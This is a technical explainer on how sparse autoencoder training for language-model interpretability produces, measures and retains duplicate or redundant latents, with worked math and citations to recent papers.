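# How Sparse Autoencoder Training Handles Duplicate and Redundant Latents

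## What is a duplicate latent in a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. These parts are called latents. Ideally, each latent would stand for one property that the model represents, and each such property would have only one latent. In practice, an SAE often ends up with several latents for the same property, which are called duplicates. They are easy to overlook because an SAE full of them can reproduce the model's activity just as well as an SAE without any.

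### From activations to a sparse sum

A language model converts each input token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and each layer produces a new list. Each list is an activation vector, written $x$, and its length is $n$. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much SAE research uses, $n$ is 768. The individual entries of $x$ seldom mean anything by themselves. Most work on SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) states as the idea that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activation vectors. Under this hypothesis, $x$ is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. If the directions can overlap a little, the space has room for far more than $n$ concepts, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

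An SAE attempts to undo the sum. Its first half, the encoder, computes one non-negative number for each latent:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from those numbers:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive values too. The activation of latent $i$ is $z_i$, and its decoder direction is $d_i$, column $i$ of the decoder matrix. A latent is active, or fires, when $z_i$ is above zero, and it then adds the vector $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. The $m$ decoder directions form the dictionary. The researcher chooses $m$, usually well above $n$. For example, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs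 on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, apart from an auxiliary term, as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second term grows with the activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A penalty like this is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same $x$ in many ways, and most of them use nearly every latent at once, which wouldn't help explain $x$.

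An early and still common choice for $S(z)$ is the L1 norm, which for non-negative activations is their sum. Doubling the length of $d_i$ and halving $z_i$ would halve the penalty on that latent without changing the product $z_i d_i$, so implementations hold every decoder direction at length 1. Even with this constraint, the L1 norm pulls all positive activations toward zero, including those that were already correct.

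Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and put a hard limit in its place. Their encoder is

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

where $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The main loss is then the squared error alone. The number of latents active on an input, which the literature calls L0, becomes a setting that the researcher picks in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give 32 to 150 as the common range for $k$.

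With a fixed $k$, a simple input uses as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, applies the limit to the whole batch instead, keeping the $B \times k$ largest activations across $B$ inputs, so the number of latents can vary by input. In their tests, some inputs used one latent and others more than 80. Outside training there is no batch to rank, so BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each training batch, averaged over many batches. To reduce the number of dead latents, those that no longer fire on any input, both TopK and BatchTopK usually add a small auxiliary loss that trains them to reconstruct the error left by the live latents.

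### Features, latents and their order

Many papers use the word "feature" both for a property of the model and for a unit of the SAE. The ambiguity matters mainly when describing two units that capture the same property. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, therefore use separate words. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not an SAE has found it, and a latent is a unit of the SAE, made of an encoder row, an activation and a decoder direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, prefer "latent" for the further reason that the method still has to establish whether a unit corresponds to one of the model's features.

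Latents carry index numbers, but the numbers mean nothing. Suppose someone shuffles the latents of a finished SAE, moving each encoder row, bias and decoder column together. If $P$ is the matrix that performs the shuffle, the activations become $Pz$ and the decoder becomes $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$. The reconstruction is then

$$W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}Pz + b_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

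because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. The sparsity rules are equally indifferent to order. L1 adds up the activations, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms; TopK and BatchTopK select by size and not by position. An SAE with $m$ latents thus has $m!$ labellings, all of which compute the same function at the same loss. Nothing places the members of a duplicate pair next to each other, either. They may sit at indices 12 and 60,000.

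Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that two training runs may produce the same dictionary with the latents numbered differently, so the latents have to be matched before two SAEs can be compared. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total agreement. A method that needs less computation matches each latent to the most similar direction in the other dictionary, even if that direction is already matched to another latent. On their SAEs, the two methods produced almost the same matched set, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1.

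The methods do sometimes disagree, though. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that when the lower-compute method gives a latent a closer partner, the one-to-one method has paired that partner with another latent. Duplicates would produce this pattern. If one dictionary holds two copies of a direction and the other holds one, the lower-compute method matches both copies to it, while the one-to-one method must match one copy to a different latent.

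### Two kinds of duplicate

Duplicate latents are two or more latents in the same SAE whose decoder directions are the same or nearly the same, where "nearly" depends on the similarity measure and the threshold. This definition doesn't specify how the copies divide the feature between them, which they can do in two quite different ways.

Suppose a feature with direction $d$ is present at strength 4 on two inputs, A and B, and we ignore everything else in the activation vectors. One latent can represent the feature by firing at 4 on both inputs. Two latents with the same direction can also represent it. If both fire at 2 on each input, we call them co-firing duplicates. If one fires at 4 only on A and the other fires at 4 only on B, we call them context-split duplicates.

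| Arrangement | Reconstruction on input A | Reconstruction on input B |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | $4d$ | $4d$ |
| Co-firing duplicates | $2d + 2d = 4d$ | $2d + 2d = 4d$ |
| Context-split duplicates | $4d + 0d = 4d$ | $0d + 4d = 4d$ |

If $d$ is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), every cell of the table equals (2.4, 3.2). The reconstruction loss is zero in all three rows, so it cannot keep duplicates out of a dictionary.

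Co-firing and context-split duplicates differ only in their encoders. Co-firing duplicates can both have the encoder row $d/2$, so each gives 2 when the input contains $4d$. An uneven split, such as 1 and 3, works equally well. Context-split duplicates need something in the input that distinguishes A from B. Suppose that A is $4d + 4a$ and B is $4d + 4b$, where $a$ and $b$ are context directions and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Let the first latent have the encoder row $d - b$ and the second $d - a$. On A, the first row gives 4 and the second gives $4 - 4 = 0$. On B, the values are reversed. Each latent fires in only one of the two contexts, but both add the same direction when they fire.

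Two latents can split a feature by its strength rather than by context. In a proof by Suvorikova and colleagues, one latent covers a feature when the feature's strength is at most 2, and another covers it above 2. The two latents have the same direction and never fire on the same input, and the reconstruction is exact.

Published descriptions do not always cover both co-firing and context-split duplicates. Barez and colleagues define duplication broadly, as several units that encode the same or similar concepts, but add that duplicates tend to fire together, which is not true of context-split ones. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead focuses on separate latents that handle different contexts of a single concept. It classifies this as feature splitting, a related phenomenon with its own literature.

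### Splitting, absorption and composition

Exact copies are the simple case. Trained SAEs also contain latents that overlap in part, and three mechanisms account for much of the overlap.

Feature splitting occurs when several more selective latents replace one general latent, typically in a larger dictionary. In an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B model, Chanin and colleagues found no single latent for "starts with L". One latent fired on tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another on tokens that begin with a capital L. They do not consider this much of a problem, since both latents are easy to identify. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats a similar case as more serious. In its example, a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general, even though the model may use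 that general category.

The directions of such siblings are similar because each contains the general feature, and they differ because each adds something specific. Suppose each sibling's direction is the general direction plus $r$ times a specific one, rescaled to length 1, and that the general and specific directions are all perpendicular to one another. The cosine between two siblings (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is then $1/(1 + r^2)$, which is 0.5 when $r = 1$, 0.8 when $r = 0.5$, and 1 when $r = 0$. Context-split duplicates are therefore the limiting case of splitting, where $r = 0$. Suvorikova and colleagues use this limit as their idealised model of a split.

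Feature absorption requires a hierarchy in which a specific feature never occurs without a general one. For example, every "short" token is also a token that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues observed that the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". The latent for "short" supplies the missing content, because its decoder direction includes some of the general direction. They reproduced the effect in a toy model with four known features, one of which could occur only together with another. The specific latent's decoder direction was the sum of both features. For two features at right angles, the cosine between that sum and the general direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

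Real cases can be much harder to spot. In the Gemma SAE, the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a separately trained classifier used to detect an initial S. The main latent's cosine was about five times as high, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so the two contributed similar amounts along that direction. Two latents can therefore share information even when the cosine between their decoder directions is low.

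In feature composition, one latent represents a combination of independent features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active per object. A larger SAE may instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that "blue square" fires alone. If the six underlying directions are orthogonal and contribute equally, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.5 with "blue circle" and "red square", and 0 with "red circle". Each of the nine latents then has a cosine of 0.5 with four others, and none is a copy of another.

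### What duplicates cost

The most direct effect of duplicate latents is to reduce capacity, because a latent that repeats an existing direction is not available for a feature that the dictionary lacks. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one direction along which the activations varied a great deal. A second SAE, whose training also took the model's output into account, used two. Beyond the first token, replacing the value along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output.

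Duplicates also make the number of latents an unreliable measure of how many distinct features an SAE has found. The researcher chooses the total number of latents, and even the number of live latents is an overcount when some are copies. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a duplication rate alongside the reconstruction loss and the share of dead latents.

In practice, duplicate latents matter most because they can make interventions misleading. To test whether a latent matters, researchers often set its activation to zero and check whether the corresponding behaviour disappears. Barez and colleagues note that if the behaviour persists, the model may be expressing the concept through redundant units. In the worked example, switching off one of two co-firing duplicates leaves the feature in place at strength 2. With context-split duplicates, switching off the first latent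 removes the feature completely on inputs like A but leaves it at its full strength of 4 on inputs like B. Someone who found that latent through inputs like A, and tests it only on those, will see the feature vanish and miss that it remains on the others.

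## How are duplicates measured, and how common are they?

Published estimates of the share of latents in a standard SAE that are redundant range from almost zero to about 15%, probably in part because studies measure redundancy differently. Two latents can match in their decoder directions, in the inputs on which they fire, or in their effect on the model's output, and latents that match in one respect may differ in the others.

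### Three ways to compare two latents

The cheapest comparison needs only the decoder weights. Because every decoder direction has length 1, the cosine between two of them is simply their dot product:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(i,j) = d_i \cdot d_j$$

Activation similarity compares when, and how strongly, two latents fire. Suvorikova and colleagues define it as

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]}}$$

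where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Activations are never negative, so the value lies between 0 (the latents never fire together) and 1 (one activation is always the same multiple of the other). The co-firing duplicates of the earlier example, which both fire at 2 on inputs A and B, score $4/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 1$. An uneven split of 1 and 3 also scores 1. The context-split pair scores 0.

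Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when someone removes each latent's contribution. Let $F$ be the part of the model that turns the activation vector $x$ into an output, such as the scores for the next token. Removing latent $i$ changes that output by

$$e_i(x) = F(x - z_i d_i) - F(x)$$

and the similarity of two latents is the normalised average product of their changes:

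$$s_{\text{caus}}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_i \cdot e_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2}}$$

It runs from −1 for opposite effects to 1 for matching ones. Suvorikova and colleagues use all three formulas to compare latents from different SAEs, but the formulas work equally well for latents in the same SAE.

Their first result is that decoder cosine and activation similarity do not constrain each other at all, even when the reconstruction is perfect. The proof uses two latents at each extreme. The pair described earlier, which divides a feature by strength, has a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. At the opposite extreme, two features with perpendicular directions $g_1$ and $g_2$ always occur together at the same strength $z$, so that $x = z(g_1 + g_2)$. If each feature has its own latent, both latents fire at $z$ on every input. Their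 activation similarity is 1 and their decoder cosine is 0.

Applied to the kinds of pair discussed so far, the formulas give these values:

| Pair of latents | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-firing duplicates, equal shares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context-split duplicates | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular features that always occur together | 0 | 1 | anywhere from −1 to 1 |

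Causal similarity cannot identify context-split duplicates, even though it concerns what latents do. Removing latent $i$ changes nothing where it does not fire, so $e_i$ is zero there. Two latents that never fire together must therefore score 0, even if they do exactly the same job on different inputs.

For latents that do fire together, the score also depends on which directions the rest of the model responds to. If the output responds to changes in $x$ through a fixed matrix $J$, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

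$$s_{\text{caus}}(i,j) = \rho(i,j)\,\cos(J d_i,\, J d_j)$$

The matrix $J$ can erase some directions and keep others. Their example uses two perpendicular unit vectors, $u$ and $v$, and gives the latents the directions $u + \epsilon v$ and $u - \epsilon v$, rescaled to length 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the decoder cosine is 0.98, so the pair would count as duplicates under almost any threshold. But if $J$ erases $u$ and keeps $v$, the two latents push the output in opposite directions, and merging them would destroy a distinction that the model uses. This constructed example proves only that a high decoder cosine is not enough to show that two latents share a function.

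Decoder cosine has a clear advantage, though, when a feature has split by context. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of a split, one SAE has a parent latent, and another SAE has several children that divide the parent's inputs among them. All the latents share one decoder direction, so the decoder cosine between any two of them is 1. If child $i$ has activation energy $m_i$ (its summed squared activations) out of a total $m$, its activation similarity to the parent is $\sqrt{m_i/m}$. Two equal children each score about 0.71 and ten equal children about 0.32, while the score between any two children is 0. The more finely a feature splits, the harder the split is to detect from activations.

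### From pairs to a score for the whole dictionary

An SAE with 24,576 latents has about 302 million pairs of latents. Most researchers therefore look only at each latent's closest neighbour. The nearest-neighbour cosine of latent $i$ is

$$c_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; d_i \cdot d_j$$

Jin and colleagues use the same search during training to choose which pairs to penalize. Researchers describe a finished dictionary by either averaging $c_i$ over all latents or reporting the share of latents whose $c_i$ exceeds a threshold, often 0.9. Chance alone would not produce values that high, since by a rough calculation, 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions would have nearest-neighbour cosines of about 0.15.

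The average nearest-neighbour cosine can hide duplicates. If a tenth of the latents have an exact copy and the rest have a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.3, the average is 0.37. A dictionary with no copies has the same average if every latent has a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.37. A rise in the average may therefore mean more copies or a slight increase in similarity across the whole dictionary.

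A threshold count separates those two dictionaries, but it ignores any pair below the cutoff. At a threshold of 0.9, it would exclude the splitting siblings from the earlier calculation, which have a cosine of 0.8. The count also ignores how the copies group together. For 100 latents, it is 100 whether they form 50 identical pairs, with 50 surplus latents, or one cluster of identical copies, with 99 surplus. Neither the average nor the count uses activations, so neither can distinguish co-firing duplicates from context-split ones, or a working copy from a dead latent.

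Both scores also miss pairs of latents with opposite directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes pairs of frequently active latents whose directions are nearly opposite. Latent activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. The cosine between the two is close to −1, so a search for the largest cosine misses them. These pairs are not duplicates under the definition used here, but they matter when counting how many separate lines a dictionary covers.

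Another score averages the absolute cosine similarity over every pair of latents in the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses it to detect a badly chosen L0. The idea is that latents become less perpendicular to one another when each mixes in pieces of many features. In toy models with known features, the score was lowest at the correct L0. The score is nearly useless for finding duplicates, because they make up so few of the pairs. Even if every latent in a dictionary of 24,576 had an exact duplicate, only one pair in 24,575 would be duplicates, and they would raise the average by at most 0.00004.

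### Two meanings of "composition"

Some papers report a "composition" score, but the term refers to two different measurements. *Tree SAE* (2026), a paper on hierarchical dictionaries, uses it for the average nearest-neighbour cosine similarity and treats a high value as a sign that several latents represent the same information.

Leask and colleagues introduced the other measurement, which uses a meta-SAE, a smaller SAE trained on the decoder directions of the original. If the meta-SAE can rebuild those directions from a few shared parts, the original latents are probably combinations of those parts. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. Using about four meta-latents per direction, it explained 55.47% of the variance. For example, it broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

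The two scores can disagree. In the earlier example of nine latents for coloured shapes, every nearest-neighbour cosine is 0.5, which suggests no duplication, yet six parts rebuild all nine directions exactly. A large dictionary made of exact pairs, with no other structure, has a nearest-neighbour cosine of 1 everywhere, but a meta-SAE one-twentieth its size would rebuild it poorly. Only the nearest-neighbour score directly measures duplication. Comparing "composition" scores across papers is meaningless without checking which score each paper used.

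### Counts within one dictionary

Whether latents look like duplicates can depend on whether one compares their encoder or decoder directions. In an early example from *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one input in 10,000. Of these rare latents, 97.5% had an encoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's mean, and 95% fired together on one input. Their decoder directions had little in common, so they are not duplicates in the sense used here. A count based on decoder directions would have missed this cluster, which took up more than half the dictionary.

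Removing the cluster barely affected the SAE's reconstruction, which preserved 91% of the model's performance instead of 92%. A run with a different random seed produced nearly the same encoder direction. Nanda then tried to prevent the cluster by keeping a new SAE's weights perpendicular to that direction, but a new cluster formed along a different one.

Later studies mostly look for duplicates by comparing decoder directions, and they find very few close pairs in standard TopK SAEs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs with 24,576 latents each on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. In the ordinary TopK SAEs, essentially no latent had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.9 with any other latent. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of latents did, and the share was lower at higher L0.

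Duplicates are expected in the Switch design. To save computation, it divides the latents among smaller SAEs, called experts, and sends each input to only one of them. A feature that appears in inputs for several experts needs a latent in each. Because only one expert runs at a time, these copies never fire together, which makes them context-split duplicates. Since the 0.9 threshold detects these copies, the zero for TopK is unlikely to be a failure of the measure. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) applied the same threshold to a related design and also found far more similar latents when one expert handled each input than when two or more did.

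Mudide and colleagues conclude that strict duplicates probably reduce the capacity of a Switch SAE by up to 10%. If the duplicates come in pairs, one latent in each pair is still needed, so only half the latents counted as duplicates are wasted.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also found almost no near-duplicates. They trained nine TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using three random seeds at each of $k = 64$, 128 and 256. Near-duplicates made up about 0% of the dictionary at every $k$, even excluding dead latents.

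Results are similar for much larger SAEs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined several from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. Some had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97. In the one SAE the authors checked closely, with about 262,000 latents, every one of those neighbours was dead across more than 250 million tokens. Even 100 such latents would be less than 0.04% of that dictionary, and no pair would contain two working copies. The authors suspect that the sparsity penalty killed one latent in each pair once the two became too close, but they did not test this.

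The same paper found many more close pairs in an SAE with 7,680 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on the image-recognition network Inception-v1. A meaningful fraction of its latents had a very similar neighbour. The paper notes that these may be duplicates, which L1 does little to discourage. This SAE differs from the Gemma Scope ones in model, data and training, so the comparison cannot show that L1 is responsible.

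*Beyond Sparsity* (Pan, Wang and Lei, 2025) reports that only 85% of the latents in standard TopK SAEs are unique. That makes 15% redundant, much more than the counts above. These SAEs are the baseline for the paper's proposed denoising method. The experiments used Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. For Pythia-70M they used layer 3, the same layer in which Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates.

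The two results are hard to reconcile if both groups counted the same thing, but they may not have. The poster for *Beyond Sparsity* gives the 85% without the rule for deciding that two latents are the same. Its example of redundancy is two latents that share a written explanation, "words ending in 'ing'", and part of the study's evaluation measures how varied such explanations are. Latents can easily share an explanation while their directions differ, as siblings from a split feature often would. If the rule was loose, the 15% would include many partial overlaps that a threshold of 0.9 excludes. The figure is reasonable evidence of redundancy in a broad sense, but it should not be quoted as the share of near-identical decoder directions.

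### Comparisons between dictionaries

Some of the best-known numbers in this literature come from comparing latents across two SAEs rather than within one. A high cosine between two such latents means that both runs found the same direction. This is usually a good sign, but it doesn't show whether either SAE contains duplicates of its own.

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes using a method they call stitching. They inserted a latent from their 1,536-latent GPT-2 SAE into the 768-latent one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents tended to reduce the error if their highest cosine similarity with any direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The larger SAE had 657 of these "novel" latents, 43% of its dictionary. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where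 it was active, the smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77, compared with 0.48 elsewhere.

Latents above 0.7 tended to make the reconstruction worse because they added features that the smaller SAE already rebuilt. In the worked example, if the smaller SAE already rebuilds a feature at $4d$, an inserted copy that also fires at 4 brings the total to $8d$, for a squared error of 16. Duplicates that train together avoid this because their encoders adjust to each other and split the feature. Leask and colleagues avoided it by swapping, which meant removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE before adding their counterparts from the larger one.

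The 0.7 threshold came from exploratory analysis of the GPT-2 SAEs and was lowered to 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Even 0.7 is lenient for counting duplicates. In the toy absorption example described earlier, the specific latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the general direction, so it would narrowly count as a match.

Between these two GPT-2 dictionaries, decoder cosine was a good guide to activation similarity. Above a cosine of 0.5, the R² between the two measures was 0.87. The same can't be assumed for neighbours within a dictionary. Lim and colleagues found that latents that recur across seeds had a median activation correlation of 0.90 with their matches in another run, but at most 0.03 with their nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. This suggests that for most of these latents, the nearest neighbour in the same dictionary fires on other inputs.

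Comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds is a stricter test of agreement, since everything else about the training can stay fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if one-to-one matching paired it with the same latent in the other SAE by both encoder and decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the share was 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run.

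Surplus copies account for little of the disagreement between runs. One-to-one matching leaves them without a partner, while the looser rule counts them as matched and could inflate a consistency score. When Paulo and Belrose tried both rules, the shared fraction hardly changed. Most of the unmatched latents therefore lack a close counterpart in the other run.

The Pythia-70M experiments also support this. Lim and colleagues called a latent stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other seeds. After a billion training tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$. Dead latents explain part of the drop at $k = 256$, but only about 16% of the live latents there were stable. Near-duplicates stayed at about 0% throughout. A dictionary can therefore have almost no near-duplicates and still differ almost entirely from one trained with another seed.

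Lim and colleagues also measured crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded latents tended to be more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. When they compared a stable latent with an unstable one at $k = 64$, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. Moderate similarity to other latents is thus a poor reason to consider a latent redundant, and a penalty on all similar directions would fall most heavily on the latents most likely to reappear in another run.

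## Why does ordinary training leave duplicates in place?

Duplicates can remain in a trained dictionary for three reasons. The loss may be the same whether a latent appears once or twice, so training does nothing to remove the extra copy. The loss may be lower when latents overlap, so training creates the overlap. Or a better dictionary may exist, but gradient descent stops before reaching it. Evidence for one reason is rarely evidence for the others, and each needs a different remedy.

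### What a copy costs

The earlier example had a feature with direction $d$ at strength 4 on two inputs, A and B. These are the costs, added up over both inputs:

| Arrangement | Squared error | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 0 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Co-firing duplicates | 0 | (2 + 2) + (2 + 2) = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Context-split duplicates | 0 | (4 + 0) + (0 + 4) = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

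L1 is the same in every row. If two latents share a direction $d$ and their activations add up to $s$, the reconstruction is $sd$ and the L1 norm is $s$, however they divide the total. L0 is higher only for the co-firing pair, because a context-split pair uses one latent per input, as a single latent would.

A short calculation shows why training with L1 leaves a co-firing pair alone. On an input where the feature has strength $s$ and both copies fire, the loss is

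$$\mathcal{L} = (s - z_1 - z_2)^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2)$$

The loss has the same derivative, $\lambda - 2(s - z_1 - z_2)$, with respect to both activations. Plain gradient descent changes both encoder rows by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. The sum $z_1 + z_2$ settles at $s - \lambda/2$, the same value a single latent would reach.

L1 does slightly penalize near copies that fire together. If their cosine is $c$ and the feature's direction lies midway between theirs, the L1 norm is $s\sqrt{2/(1+c)}$, which is 2.6% above $s$ at a cosine of 0.9. This excess disappears if one latent takes over or if the two directions converge, so L1 can turn near copies into exact ones.

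*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) argues the opposite, that L1 suppresses a redundant copy because the copy adds to the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction. L1 does reduce surplus activation, but the loss determines only the total, not how the copies share it. If two copies both fire at 4, the reconstruction is $8d$, and the loss falls as the total comes down towards 4. The two activations have equal gradients, so they fall together until each is near 2, and both copies still fire.

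Trained crosscoders provide evidence of this. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but is trained on the activations of two models at once, for example a base model and its chat-tuned version. Each latent has one activation and two decoder vectors, one per model, and the L1 penalty multiplies the activation by the sum of the two vectors' lengths. If a concept exists in both models, one shared latent with two vectors of length 1, firing at $f$, has a penalty of $2f$. Two latents firing at $f$, each with a vector of length 1 for one model and length 0 for the other, have the same total penalty. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified this equivalence and found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1, in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B.

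They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 of 100, and the problem nearly vanished. They attribute this to latents competing for a limited number of active slots, which makes duplicates inefficient. The cost table supports this explanation for their case, because the two halves of a split concept fire together, but the explanation would not apply to context-split duplicates. BatchTopK also removes the penalty on decoder lengths, so competition may not explain the whole improvement.

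Even for co-firing duplicates, TopK acts less directly than the L0 column suggests. The number of active latents is fixed, so a second copy does harm only by displacing a latent that would have contributed more. If an input has fewer than $k$ features worth representing, the copy displaces nothing useful. While both copies rank among the $k$ largest, their gradients are equal, as under L1. TopK removes a copy only when its activation falls below the cutoff. For example, if two copies fire at 1 and 3 and the cutoff is 1.5, the weaker one drops out and training raises the other to 4. If both fired at 2 with the same cutoff, both would stay.

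### What the encoder must do to split a feature by context

Neither L1 nor L0 penalizes context-split duplicates, yet ordinary TopK SAEs had almost no close pairs of any kind in the counts reported earlier. A likely reason is that the encoder has to switch each copy off in exactly the right places.

In the earlier example, the two encoder rows were $d - b$ and $d - a$, where $a$ and $b$ are the directions of the two contexts. More generally, let the rows be $d - \beta b$ and $d - \beta a$, and let $s$ be the strength of the feature and $t$ the strength of the context. In context $b$, the second latent correctly gives $s$. The first gives $s - \beta t$, which the encoder sets to zero only if $\beta \geq s/t$. The earlier numbers, $\beta = 1$ and $s = t = 4$, just meet this condition. If the context weakens to 3, the first latent fires at 1, so the total is 5 instead of 4 and the squared error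 is 1.

A larger $\beta$ prevents this leak but magnifies any stray component along $a$ or $b$, and superposition makes such components common. Exactly one of the two contexts must also be present whenever the feature occurs. The squared error is 16 when neither context is present, because both latents fire at 4, and also when both are present at full strength, because neither latent fires. A single latent with encoder row $d$ reconstructs the feature correctly on all these inputs.

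The reconstruction loss therefore works against a context split unless the contexts are unusually easy to tell apart. A TopK cutoff makes the split somewhat easier, because a latent's activation in the wrong context only has to stay below the cutoff. Switch SAEs assign each input to an expert before any latent fires, so the encoder doesn't have to separate the contexts itself. They had far more near copies than ordinary TopK SAEs, which suggests that context-split duplicates are rare in large part because the encoder has difficulty separating contexts.

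Some splits are impossible for an ordinary encoder. In the split by strength that Suvorikova and colleagues use in their proof, the first latent must output $z$ for every strength $z$ up to 2 and zero above that. But a latent's value before the activation function is linear in $z$, so a latent that equals $z$ up to 2 also equals $z$ beyond it. Training could produce such a pair only if something else in the input indicated the feature's strength.

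### Why absorption lowers the loss

With partial overlap, the loss can actually fall. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a general feature with direction $g$ and a specific feature with direction $h$ that never occurs without it. The directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the general feature's activation that the specific latent has taken over on inputs with both features (the paper calls it $\delta$). The two latents have these weights:

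| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| General | $g - \alpha h$ | $g$ |
| Specific | $h$ | $h + \alpha g$ |

The general latent's encoder row has a negative component, as in the context-split example. On an input with only the general feature, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $g$. On an input with both, the activations are $1 - \alpha$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

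$$(1-\alpha)\,g + (h + \alpha g) = g + h$$

This is exact for every $\alpha$. The cost is not the same for every $\alpha$, however. If both features occur with probability $p_{gh}$ and the general feature alone with probability $p_g$, the average L1 norm is

$$p_{gh}(2 - \alpha) + p_g$$

Each increase in $\alpha$ therefore lowers the loss, all the way to full absorption at $\alpha = 1$.

The proof lets the vector $h + \alpha g$ grow longer than 1, which saves some L1 for free. With the usual unit-length constraint, a recalculation gives

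$$p_{gh}\left(1 - \alpha + \sqrt{1+\alpha^2}\right) + p_g$$

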